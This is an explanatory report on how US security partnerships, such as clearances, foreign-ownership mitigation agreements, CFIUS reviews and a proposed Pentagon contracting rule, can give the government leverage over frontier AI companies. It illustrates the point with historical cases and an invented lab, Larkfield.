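# Government leverage over AI companies gained through security partnerships

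## Why security help could give a government influence over AI companies

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal from them, and few private companies can keep out a determined state on their own. Many people therefore want governments to help protect the labs or make them protect themselves. In a security partnership, a state helps protect a company or sets the terms of its protection, whether or not the company had a choice.

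A security partnership can also give the state leverage, meaning the power to obtain something beyond the stated security purpose by granting help, withholding it or making threats. People fear that the state could use this leverage to influence whom a company hires, which foreign investors and partners it keeps, what it releases and to whom, and what research it pursues. For example, an official who decides whether a company hears about Chinese hacking plans could hint at fuller briefings if the company dropped a certain investor. Some influence over these matters may be proper, since a government that shares secrets with a company has good reason to care who works there. The issue became practical in the United States in 2026, with disputes over military use of AI, the release of new models and research into cryptography.

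### What the companies hold and what a state can supply

Spies mainly target the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Spies also want the research methods that would let a rival train its own model, and early knowledge of what unreleased models can do.

Some of those models have direct military uses. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because it was skilled at cyberattack tasks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that by June, press reports described the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and the defense of government networks, using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Someone who stole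 the model's weights could try to use it the same way against US networks.

A government can offer a lab several kinds of protection:

- Threat intelligence: warnings about who is attacking and how, often from interception that no private company may lawfully carry out.
- Cleared staff: people who hold a personnel clearance, the US government's finding that a person may see classified information. Without them, nobody at the company can read the more sensitive warnings.
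- Secure sites: buildings and networks fit for secret work. A company also needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may hold classified information.
- Counterintelligence: the work of finding foreign spies, including employees whom a foreign service has recruited.
- Testing: attempts to break a lab's defenses, or to measure what its models could do for an attacker, with the help of classified knowledge.

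The state is hard to replace as a security partner because labs can hire guards and security testers on the open market but can't buy clearances or intercepted messages there. Labs also want things from government that have little to do with protection. The Cairo Review essay lists chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets.

Security help differs from required security, ordinary regulation and state ownership. An agency provides help when it briefs a lab about a hacking group, and the lab can decline. An agency requires security when it makes a lab move its weights to a guarded site or lose a contract. Ordinary regulation applies published rules to every firm in a class, and a firm can usually challenge them in court. Ownership gives the state a shareholder's votes or vetoes, as with the stake the Trump administration took in the chipmaker Intel. Officials often write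 the terms of provided help and required security for one company and never publish them, so outsiders have trouble seeing what else the state received.

### How help turns into leverage

Much of the evidence comes from the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American agencies asked private companies to help fight terrorism. The law professor Jon Michaels examined those arrangements in "Deputizing Homeland Security", published in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010).

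The simplest mechanism is dependence, in which a company comes to rely on something the state can stop supplying. Before 2001 the courier company FedEx steadily refused police requests for assistance. Afterwards it cooperated fully, and even opened packages at the government's request. It became the first private company with a seat on the FBI's regional terrorism task force, got a license to run its own police force, and received more specific threat data than businesses usually get. Its competitor UPS acted on requests only when legally compelled. Michaels asks whether UPS then had to spend more on its own security, and whether customers and shareholders might move to FedEx as a result. He offers no figures to show that they did. His stronger argument is that sharing a warning with more firms does not use it up, so unless a firm is itself a security risk, officials have little reason to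 withhold a warning from it except to reserve it as a reward.

Inspection access lets officials learn what a company is doing and planning. Global Crossing, whose fiber-optic network connected 27 nations, had a national security agreement, a contract in which a company accepts government conditions so that a deal or business may go ahead. Under its terms, as described in press reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2013), the company had to keep a network operations center on American soil that officials could visit with 30 minutes' warning. The agreement also allowed only US citizens whom the government had screened and sworn to secrecy to handle surveillance requests, and in many cases they could not tell the company's own executives and directors about the requests. An inspector with similar access to an AI lab could learn about training runs and unreleased models long before the public did.

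Working closely together can also lead companies and agencies to skip legal procedures, even without any threat. The FBI contracted with telephone companies to process its formal demands for customer records, and the companies' employees moved into FBI offices with FBI e-mail accounts. As Michaels recounts from a Justice Department inspector general's report, the employees, one of whom kept an e-mail folder called "TEAM USA", soon told agents about a quicker kind of letter that the law reserves for emergencies. They drafted these letters for the agents to sign, and later let agents look at data before any paperwork existed.

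Approval rights matter most for foreign ties. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) describes the spread of such reviews to more and more deals. Between 1998 and 2009 the committee received more than 1,800 filings and opened only 37 in-depth reviews. By the early 2020s it was reviewing hundreds of transactions a year, and presidents had ordered companies to undo deals after closing. A 2018 law extended the committee's authority to minority stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier AI company raising money abroad could easily fall under this law.

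Companies normally manage legal risk by spending more on the contract at the start. Eichensehr and Hwang argue that this works badly when nobody can predict whether the committee will step in. That uncertainty gives a company a reason to please the reviewers before they ask for anything. Defense contractors with foreign owners face a related demand called foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) mitigation, under which they accept limits on boards, ownership and access in exchange for a facility clearance.

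Secrecy makes the other mechanisms harder to resist. CFIUS will not confirm that a deal is under review, and it keeps its agreements with companies confidential, for the sound reason that filings describe security risks and business secrets. But this makes it hard for a company to complain to the press or Congress about a condition it thinks is unfair. Michaels adds that companies fear looking unpatriotic. Soon after the 2001 attacks, the CIA told executives of Western Union, the money-transfer company, that the country was fighting for its survival and that the agency wanted them to be patriots. The company reportedly then supplied transaction data and live video of people wiring money. Ashley Deeks points out in *Secrecy Surrogates* that secrecy also spares the executive branch from having to defend its decisions in public.

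The last mechanism is discretion over permits and contracts unrelated to the security question. Agencies ordinarily have to choose contractors on price and quality, unless a statute or regulation makes an exception. Michaels contrasts this "official script" with an unofficial one, in which intelligence officers devise their own rewards and punishments, which leads to bargaining over favors.

In the best-known accusation of this kind, Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the telephone company Qwest, said that his company lost government contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars after he refused an NSA request for customer records. The ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* reported that he made the claim while appealing a conviction for insider trading. The claim helped his defense because the expected contracts would explain his optimistic public forecasts about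 the company. Later that month, Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that newly unsealed court documents contradicted him. The episode shows how a government could punish a company for refusing a request, but it is poor evidence that the US government did so.

These older cases cover only some of the four matters. Global Crossing's agreement gave officials a say over who held certain jobs, and CFIUS deals directly with foreign ties. The FedEx, telephone and Western Union cases mostly concern customers' data or parcels, and have almost no bearing on what a company may release or research.

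### From soft nationalization to staged control

Writers on AI policy expect government influence to go further in their field. "Soft nationalization", a forecast that entered the debate in 2024, holds that the US government will gain control over the labs step by step, using whichever powers suit the security concern of the moment, and will take full ownership only as a last resort. Its proponents were responding to the popular idea of a "Manhattan Project for AI", a single state program that would absorb the private labs. They thought this unlikely because several of the labs' parent companies were worth more than a trillion dollars each, AI ran through the rest of those companies' businesses, and officials would not want to lose the benefits of private competition. They also thought less drastic powers could meet most security concerns.

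Those powers range from mild to severe. Oversight could begin with reports and progress to a permanent government liaison inside the lab. Officials could advise the management, then take a board seat, then approve the choice of executives. Staff might first need security clearances, then face limits on foreign travel and, finally, conscription. Powers over customers, releases and training runs could escalate in the same way. The proposed powers affect foreign ties less directly, through bans on certain foreign customers, export controls on research and limits on former employees' work for rival states. None of them deals with foreign investors. The term "nationalization" is too broad to be of much use here. It can cover both a one-off government contract and a state-appointed director, yet many American industries are closely regulated without anyone calling it nationalization.

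The Cairo Review essay, from June 2026, puts the process into stages. Visibility comes first: reporting, model evaluations and security requirements, some of which were already in place through voluntary testing. Conditional permission follows, with the government gating certain deployments and having a say over models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Operational integration would bring classified development, dependence on defense contracts and priority access to hardware and power. Only if those failed, or after a crisis, would hard nationalization become a serious option. Four triggers could speed things up:

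1. a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger;
2. a major training run or leap in ability that officials learn about too late;
3. military dependence on the models;
4. a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

This projection is based on a few eventful months, and the executive order of that June rejected a licensing system. The Cairo Review is more useful on how the state would gain influence, which it expects to happen less through legislation than through improvised responses to each new crisis. This resembles the informal pattern Michaels describes, but the stakes are higher.

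### The arguments for and against state influence

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against state control of AI in general. It says that when officials own part of an industry or direct it, they end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and firms learn to court officials. R Street cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance tends to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies already in it. Kahn later worked on reform of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and prices, and concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers. R Street also expects central direction to weaken the United States against foreign competitors and fears that governments would use their position to shape the information people get from AI models. It prefers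 broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Most of this is aimed at shareholdings and profit-sharing, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies, which are very different from a briefing about hackers. The argument about courting officials still applies, though. Michaels reached it through different reasoning, arguing that a less efficient firm that cooperates can gain ground on a better one that hesitates. The Cairo Review also warns that if Washington can cut off access to American models through a secret process, foreign customers have a reason to choose Chinese models that they can download and run themselves.

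However, conditions on public help are normal. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on public works to pay prevailing wages. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 openly trades protection for information by shielding companies from civil liability for weaknesses that they first disclose to the government. Many conditions that affect the four matters are also just good security. Vetting employees helps prevent them from stealing weights, and a foreign investor with access to a lab's systems is a clear risk. A condition that goes no further than its security reason is not leverage. The difficult cases are conditions that have a real security reason but go well beyond it.

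Governments also have a strong claim to a say over dangerous technology, whether or not they help to guard it. An essay in The Cairo Review argues that a lab that withholds a model because of what attackers could do with it has already accepted that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Somebody then has to decide who gets them. An elected government answers to voters and courts in a way that a company's board does not, and a military customer can reasonably object when a supplier forbids something that the law permits. The essay also warns that labs could keep too much autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention. That risk is a good reason to give the state clear powers early, but a much weaker reason to let officials build up informal ones.

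Companies also have leverage over the government. *Public-Private Cybersecurity* (Eichensehr, 2017) describes an American system in which private firms do quasi-governmental work and the federal government at times acts more like a market participant than a regulator. Companies can refuse to help informally, as telephone companies did after the Watergate-era investigations of the 1970s, when they began insisting on formal legal process from the intelligence agencies. An agency that relies on a lab's model for its own operations has something to lose if the relationship breaks down. Even in China, where the state has far more ways to compel a company, a lab under heavy state direction could lose its best researchers, according to The Cairo Review.

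This protects a lab less if the agency can turn to a competitor, and the protection may not last. The essay lists military dependence as a trigger because a state that cannot do without a model will want guaranteed access to it and the power to override the company that made it.

Whether a particular partnership gave the state leverage depends on its details, and five questions bring them out:

1. What could the state withhold? A clearance, which has no private substitute, counts for more than a service that the company could buy elsewhere.
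2. What did the state gain on staffing, foreign ties, deployment or research direction? A threat that the company defied is not a gain, though it may frighten other companies.
3. On what legal basis did it act? Officials may rely on a statute, on a contract that the company signed, or on nothing firmer than a request.
4. Who could review it? Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, although Eichensehr and Hwang found early signs that they may defer less when the claim is mainly economic.
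5. When did it end? Some powers lapse on a fixed date, and others last until an official chooses to give them up.

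## Foreign ownership rules and facility oversight for defense contractors

A company needs a facility clearance to access classified American military information, and must let the government examine its owners, managers and premises for as long as it holds one. These rules are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993. The program is the nearest existing model for a security partnership with an AI lab, because it already places conditions on staff and foreign money in exchange for access to secrets. At least one lab, Anthropic, has joined the program.

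The rules on foreign ownership and facility oversight are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon, its parent department, and for 35 other agencies. DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

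### Getting and keeping a facility clearance

A company can't apply for a clearance itself. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, usually a contract or a bid. A lab that only wanted briefings about foreign hackers would probably not qualify, but the manual leaves open other ways to receive such briefings. The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate program for sharing classified information with critical infrastructure companies, and agencies can give individuals access outside the industrial program.

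The company then names a senior manager accountable for the site's operations, a security officer, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these posts. All must normally be US citizens, and each needs a personnel clearance at the facility's level. DCSA also looks at anyone else who holds a majority stake or can influence management. It can require them to get clearances too, or let the board pass a resolution that excludes them from classified matters. The resolution must state that the person holds no position from which they could harm the company's classified work, so a dominant founder might find this option hard to use.

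Next comes Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, which has ten questions on subjects such as foreign shareholders and contracts with foreign persons. If any answer is yes, DCSA decides whether the company is under FOCI. Under the text in the eCFR, it is if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or hurt the performance of a classified contract. Power that a foreign government has yet to use can count. The test has no percentage threshold, and officials weigh eight factors together:

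1. any record of spying against US targets;
2. any enforcement action against the company for transferring technology without permission;
3. its record of complying with US laws and contracts;
4. the type and sensitivity of the information it would see;
5. the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, traced up to the ultimate parent company;
6. security agreements between the countries involved;
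7. ownership or control by a foreign government;
8. anything else that shows a foreign interest could influence the company.

The last factor leaves officials plenty of room. A company that disagrees with a finding can appeal, but through the agency's own channels.

If the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) finds that a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence, a new applicant can't see classified information until the agency is satisfied with its mitigation measures. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith. If it can't or won't agree to acceptable terms, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company then can't bid for or win new classified contracts, but it can continue existing ones if the government customer consents. As a final step, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must then return or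 dispose of its classified material.

Cleared companies must also tell DCSA when they begin talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. For a merger or takeover, they must name the investor, supply the loan and shareholder agreements, and propose a way to deal with the foreign influence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) runs its own review in parallel when the law requires one.

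DCSA normally gives notice of a security review but may arrive unannounced. It can examine employees and every area and container under the company's control. Companies must also arrange private interviews with staff and turn over personnel files when investigators ask for them. Under the paragraph on reviews, officials should avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal effects, but the paragraph includes no similar caution about commercial secrets, such as a lab's plans for unreleased models.

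### The mitigation instruments

When the problem is foreign share ownership, DCSA chooses among five instruments based on how much control the foreign owner has. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* provides a template for each, which officials adapt to the company.

- Board resolution: for a foreign shareholder who can't put anyone on the board. The board identifies the shareholder and the shares, and certifies that the shareholder won't have access to classified information. It confirms this every year. The owner gives up no votes.
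- Security control agreement: for a foreign shareholder who has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company. The shareholder keeps the seat, and the company adds at least one outside director.
- Special security agreement: for a foreign owner who does control the company. The owner keeps a direct voice in the business but can't have a majority on the board. The company may need a special finding, called a national interest determination, before it sees the most sensitive material, such as top secret documents or intelligence sources.
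- Proxy agreement: also for a controlling owner. The owner hands its votes to three US citizens with clearances, whom the government approves and who act independently. It keeps a say only over a few drastic steps, such as a merger, bankruptcy or sale of most of the company's assets.
- Voting trust: almost the same as a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares.

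A foreign owner gives up more influence under a proxy agreement or voting trust than under a special security agreement. Those two arrangements don't limit the classified work the company can do, but a company under a special security agreement may lose access to some contracts. All three expire after five years.

Outside directors must be US citizens who live in the country, hold clearances, and have had no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA may also consider how many other boards they serve on and how long they have served. The government can therefore effectively veto candidates for these seats, but it has no seat or vote of its own.

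Every instrument except the board resolution also requires a government security committee. This is a permanent committee of the company's own board, made up of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees and any executives on the board who hold clearances. It oversees how the company handles classified information, and its chair must agree before management appoints or replaces the security officer. The committee meets DCSA at least once a year. Its chair also files an annual report on breaches of the agreement, changes of senior managers, and any coming reorganization or acquisition, so DCSA learns about major corporate plans that may have little to do with classified information.

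Much of the daily effect of mitigation comes from supplementary plans, and mitigation isn't final until DCSA approves the ones it requires. A technology control plan uses special badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-citizen employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorized to see. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks, including firewalls and email servers, from the foreign owner's. An affiliated operations plan governs services that the company and its owner provide to each other, which for an AI lab could include computing power rented from the owner's data center. A facilities location plan covers company offices close to the foreign owner's, since the two generally can't share an address.

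A company can also fall under foreign influence without selling any shares. In that case DCSA can ask it to change or end loans and contracts, reduce or diversify its foreign income, or separate the division that does classified work. A lab that earned much of its revenue from a foreign government's AI project could face such a request even if all its shareholders were American.

### A foreign fund buys into a lab

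Larkfield, an invented American lab, has a facility clearance for one Pentagon project. A foreign government's investment fund buys 8 percent of Larkfield's voting shares, later raises its stake to 15 percent and gains the right to one board seat, and finally holds 55 percent.

| Fund's position | Likely instrument | Board votes | Hiring | Visits and email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, no seat | Board resolution | The fund votes its shares but has no director | Usual rules for cleared companies | Usual rules |
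| 15%, one seat | Security control agreement | The fund's director votes on business matters; at least one outside director joins | Security committee's chair must accept the security officer; non-citizens need authorization for controlled information | Committee probably sets the notice needed for visits; a plan separates networks and email |
| 55%, option A | Special security agreement | Three outside directors, one or two executives and one or two fund directors | As at 15% | Committee sets the notice for routine business visits; the communications plan covers email, phone and video |
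| 55%, option B | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three proxy holders or trustees vote the fund's shares and elect any other directors | US citizens living in the country fill every management post that needs a clearance | No routine business visits; same kind of communications plan |

Larkfield's obligations increase when the fund's stake reaches 15 percent because the fund also gets a board seat. DCSA's example for the board resolution is a British investor who owns 10 percent and has no right to a board seat. Its example for the security control agreement is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent and has that right. If the fund had negotiated a seat with its original 8 percent, Larkfield would probably have needed the stricter security control agreement from the start.

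With a 55 percent stake, the fund could ordinarily choose most of the directors. *252.209-7002 Disclosure of Ownership or Control by a Foreign Government* (2022), a standard provision for defense contracts, defines effective control as the power, by any means, to choose a company's officers or most of its directors. But under the special security agreement, the fund would have at most two seats on a board of six or seven. It could argue for a new product or a lower research budget, but it couldn't force the board to approve either.

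The proxy agreement goes further. The fund would still own its shares, profit from them and be able to block a merger, but it would have no vote on who ran the lab or what the lab worked on. It could consult the proxy holders only as far as the agreement allowed. Larkfield would also have to be viable as a business without the fund. That could be the hardest condition for a frontier lab to meet, because it would probably have sold the majority stake to pay for chips and data centers.

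Larkfield can still employ foreign researchers, but at 15 percent and above it would need a technology control plan that kept them out of classified work and limited their access to controlled technology. Managers might come to prefer American candidates for convenience, even for teams that had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

### Inspections, delays and what they do to leverage

DCSA has broad oversight powers on paper, but GAO found the agency overstretched. It oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and about 5,500 classified computer systems in industry, and it conducted just over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025. At that rate, the average facility gets a review every 2.7 years, while Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one every 12 or 18 months. The agency had 479 people working on industrial security, 329 of them in the field, or about one field worker for every 38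 facilities.

DCSA recorded 815 security violations that year and more than 1,000 unresolved weaknesses that someone could exploit to access classified information. Both figures probably understate the problem, since DCSA did not review most sites that year. Auditors also held 12 focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff, and every group said that a central office created partly to reduce the regions' workload was understaffed. The Pentagon accepted all four of the audit's recommendations. GAO (2026) later reported that, under an August plan, the timetable for reviews would change and the remaining work on one recommendation would be finished by the end of September 2027.

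Companies with foreign investors mostly complain about delay. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, found that FOCI review and mitigation commonly takes 40 weeks or more, and that final approval of mitigation agreements and their supplements can take years. Companies also said that outside directors and security committees had too little power to settle routine questions without DCSA. This evidence comes from industry, which has an interest in lighter rules. MITRE counts 6,734 companies in its sample, but it gathered data from 105 organizations, some of which represented thousands of others.

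MITRE attributed most of the problems to how officials interpret and apply the rules, and few to the law itself. This matters for leverage because a lab waiting 40 weeks for a large contract has good reason to accept a condition it would otherwise contest, even without a threat from an official. However, an agency that visits most sites only every few years is poorly placed to follow a company's research, though it would probably pay more attention to a frontier lab than to the average contractor.

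Nobody seems to know how much mitigating foreign ownership improves security. MITRE recommended that the Pentagon fund a study of whether the mitigation works and is worth the cost. At a March 2026 meeting of the National Industrial Security Program's advisory committee, a speaker described plans for a modernized "NISP 2.0" (NISPPAC 2026).

### The effect on the four matters

These rules affect a company's foreign ties most strongly. They can determine which investors it accepts, what voting rights those investors keep, how much foreign income it takes and whether it shares an office with an affiliate. Most of this serves the stated security purpose, because an owner who can dismiss managers can also pressure them to reveal secrets. The rules would become leverage if officials demanded, for example, that a lab expel an investor when a proxy agreement would have removed the risk.

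The manual offers some protection against this. It says that the United States intends to allow foreign investment consistent with national security, and it makes protecting classified information the primary consideration once a company is under FOCI. But it also lets the government impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it believes necessary to protect classified information and contract performance. This gives the government an almost unlimited choice of means for a narrow purpose. The restrictions can also affect more than classified work. A lab with one small classified project and thousands of commercial customers has only one board of directors, so restrictions on its owner apply to the whole business.

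A company can limit this by putting its government work in a subsidiary, since DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately. DCSA may still decide that the parent needs a clearance, which must then be at the same level as the subsidiary's or higher.

The government effectively approves the people in the senior security posts and, under the stricter instruments, several directors. It can also refuse or revoke an individual's clearance. But the manual requires companies to request clearances for as few employees as they need and forbids them to build up a reserve of cleared staff. DCSA therefore doesn't vet most of the workforce at a company like Larkfield. This limits the government's influence over hiring, but it also leaves many people with access to valuable AI research unvetted.

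The program protects classified information. A lab's commercial model weights are ordinarily private property and don't become classified just because the company has a clearance, so a lab could satisfy DCSA completely and still leave its weights badly guarded. To protect the weights through this program, a government would have to change the rules or buy work that brought the weights under its control.

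The rules have less effect on research. According to the manual in the eCFR, the government can classify work that a contractor does on its own initiative only if the work includes classified information the contractor had already received and the government owns the work, controls it or had it produced. But a contractor that thinks its own idea might be sensitive has to protect it as classified while waiting for a ruling. If Larkfield's scientists discovered a new cyberattack method using public information, they could normally continue their research and publish it. If they had built on a secret method from a Pentagon briefing, they couldn't publish the result freely, and it might be difficult to separate the secret information from the public information afterwards. Labs therefore have good reason to keep cleared researchers apart from those who publish. Nuclear weapons are an exception,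 because the Department of Energy can classify some privately generated information about them under the Atomic Energy Act.

Under the manual, a company can choose its own customers, prices and release dates for ordinary commercial products without DCSA's approval. But it would breach the rules if it released a model containing classified information, and any deal to supply a foreign owner or its affiliates could need an approved plan.

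Anthropic's experience supports this reading. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users already barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, and the court found that the Pentagon did not then treat those limits as a security risk. Anthropic therefore got one of the most demanding clearances without giving up its say over how customers could use its product. The Pentagon later tried to make it drop the limits, but it used contract negotiations and other threats.

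This is a single case, from an AI company that the Pentagon was eager to use. The 18 months are nearly twice the 40 weeks in MITRE's study, although the 40 weeks cover only the review of foreign interests. A smaller lab without other income might have had more trouble waiting.

### Whether a lab can stay out

For now, a lab can avoid these rules by declining classified work. *Got It Covered?* (Friedman, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) explains that FOCI disclosure and mitigation have historically applied only to companies with facility clearances. A lab that never accepts a sponsor doesn't enter the clearance program, and one already in it can ask DCSA to end its clearance. A lab that leaves would give up classified contracts and much of its access to classified warnings, and CFIUS could still review its foreign investors.

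In Section 847 of the defense authorization act for 2020, Congress required the Pentagon to check foreign ownership on larger contracts, even when they involve no classified information. The Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024) set out the internal policy, and on May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed a contracting rule (Federal Register, 2026).

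The rule would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Companies would submit the same foreign interests form, along with contact details for any foreign beneficial owners (the people or entities that ultimately own the shares). Contracting officers couldn't award, change or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's database listed the company as eligible. If officials found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have to accept their mitigation terms when it received the award and carry them out within 90 days. A contractor that thought a later change in ownership might bring it under FOCI would have three business days to report the details.

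The proposed test also covers a broader range of harms than the existing one. For companies without clearances, the test is whether a foreign interest could use its power in a way that risks national security or compromises "sensitive data, systems, or processes". A foreign interest includes anyone who is not a US citizen or national. A noncitizen founder with a large voting stake could therefore raise concerns under the test even after decades in the United States, while an employee with a few shares and no power over the business should not.

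The Pentagon makes a strong argument for the expansion. It says that foreign adversaries have exploited the lack of checks on unclassified contracts to get at sensitive information, intellectual property and critical technologies, and that the risk depends on who owns the supplier, not necessarily on what the supplier sells. Both points seem right for an AI lab that handles unclassified military plans or maintenance records.

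The Pentagon estimates that the new system for reviewing foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. The estimate is rough because it combines the 3,774 companies that win contracts above $5 million in an average year with round-number assumptions about rival bidders and subcontractors. The law firm Pillsbury puts the number of companies subject to FOCI requirements at about 2,000 now and more than 40,000 under the new system. It also warns that officials could use the checks to eliminate bidders before awarding a contract. The Pentagon's cost estimate covers forms and databases but not FOCI mitigation.

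The 90-day deadline looks ambitious, since existing FOCI cases commonly take 40 weeks. CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, supports the rule's security aim but questions the deadline, DCSA's capacity and the confidentiality of the ownership data. A company could do everything asked of it and still miss the deadline because an official hadn't approved its plan.

For the labs, the most important part may be an exemption for commercial products and services, which would normally cover a standard subscription to an AI model. But a senior Pentagon official could override the exemption after finding that a contract posed an actual or potential risk to national security because of sensitive data, systems or processes. A contract for an AI model used to analyze military data is an obvious candidate for an override. The proposal leaves the official's post unfilled, and CODSIA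 complains that the exemption is unclear. The Pentagon left purely commercial awards out of its estimate because it couldn't predict how often officials would use the override.

This gives the official discretion over labs with foreign investors. If the override required published criteria and written reasons, a lab could plan its fundraising around the rule and challenge an arbitrary decision. Without them, a lab hoping for a large contract might turn away foreign money to avoid the question, even when a board resolution would have satisfied officials.

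The Pentagon has been slow to put the plan into effect. It originally scheduled the contracting rule for 2021, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and the final rule was still to come. If the Pentagon adopts the proposal unchanged, a lab could refuse every classified project and still face FOCI checks because a defense contractor bought its model for an unclassified system. The rule would not cover smaller deals or sales to civilian customers.

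## Security clearances as a hold over a company's staff

The industrial security rules mostly concern a company's owners and directors. Through personnel clearances, the government also decides whether individual employees can have access to classified information, and judges rarely question those decisions. An official could use this power to get a researcher taken off a project or to pressure the company to drop someone.

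### How people get and lose clearances

Employees can apply for a clearance only if an agency or a cleared company sponsors them for work that requires access to classified information. They fill in a long questionnaire about foreign relatives, travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. A trained adjudicator then applies 13 guidelines, which cover loyalty and foreign influence as well as ordinary problems such as debt and drinking. Doubts count against the applicant. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, which rules out a lab's foreign researchers.

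Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, but they now rely mainly on automated checks that flag an arrest or a sudden debt soon after it happens. They can suspend access at once while they investigate, and the employee may wait months for a decision.

A final revocation is supposed to take longer. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains, a 1960 executive order requires written reasons and a chance to respond, appear in person, and cross-examine hostile witnesses. A Pentagon directive adds a hearing and the right to a lawyer.

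The 1960 order followed the case of William Greene, the general manager of an engineering company that depended on military contracts. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance because of alleged Communist associations, and the company dismissed him because he could no longer do his job. He found work as a draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody had authorized the Pentagon to withdraw his clearance without letting him confront his accusers.

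A cleared AI researcher who lost access would probably fare better than Greene did, since most work at a lab is unclassified. But someone who tests models for nuclear weapons knowledge, or who reads intelligence about hackers, can't do that job without access. Suspending the senior manager or the security officer would do the company more damage, since it would have to replace that person or risk losing its facility clearance.

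### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

The best-known clearance case in American history, that of J. Robert Oppenheimer, tested whether the government could use the clearance process to punish policy advice. Oppenheimer had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and after the war he chaired the committee of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with it.

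In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his links with Communists in the 1930s and 1940s, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged other scientists from working on it. A three-member board heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commissioners agreed four to one, a day before his consulting contract expired. In their main opinion, they based the decision on his associations and his character, including a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an attempt to get secrets for the Soviet Union. They said they had not relied on his advice about the bomb.

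Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about an approach by Soviet contacts, which would worry an adjudicator today, but the Atomic Energy Commission knew about most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The conduct of the later hearing makes it hard to attribute the decision against him to the stricter standard President Eisenhower set in 1953. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and gave the commission reports of his conversations with his lawyers, who couldn't see some of the classified documents used against him. The physicist Isidor Rabi told the hearing board that if officials didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, they could stop consulting him.

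In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. Her department had inherited the commission's nuclear work. She found that the commission had broken its own rules, and concluded that its leaders seemed to care less about protecting secrets than about discrediting Oppenheimer in debates over nuclear weapons.

### What the courts will review

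The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the clearance decision.

The Court had two main reasons. First, the Constitution gives the president authority over access to national security information, and nobody has a right to a clearance. Second, a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might betray secrets, perhaps under pressure, and the Court thought outsiders without the relevant expertise couldn't sensibly second-guess it. The board could still check whether the employee's post required a clearance and whether the agency had followed its procedures. The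 government had conceded in its brief that the board could review the procedures.

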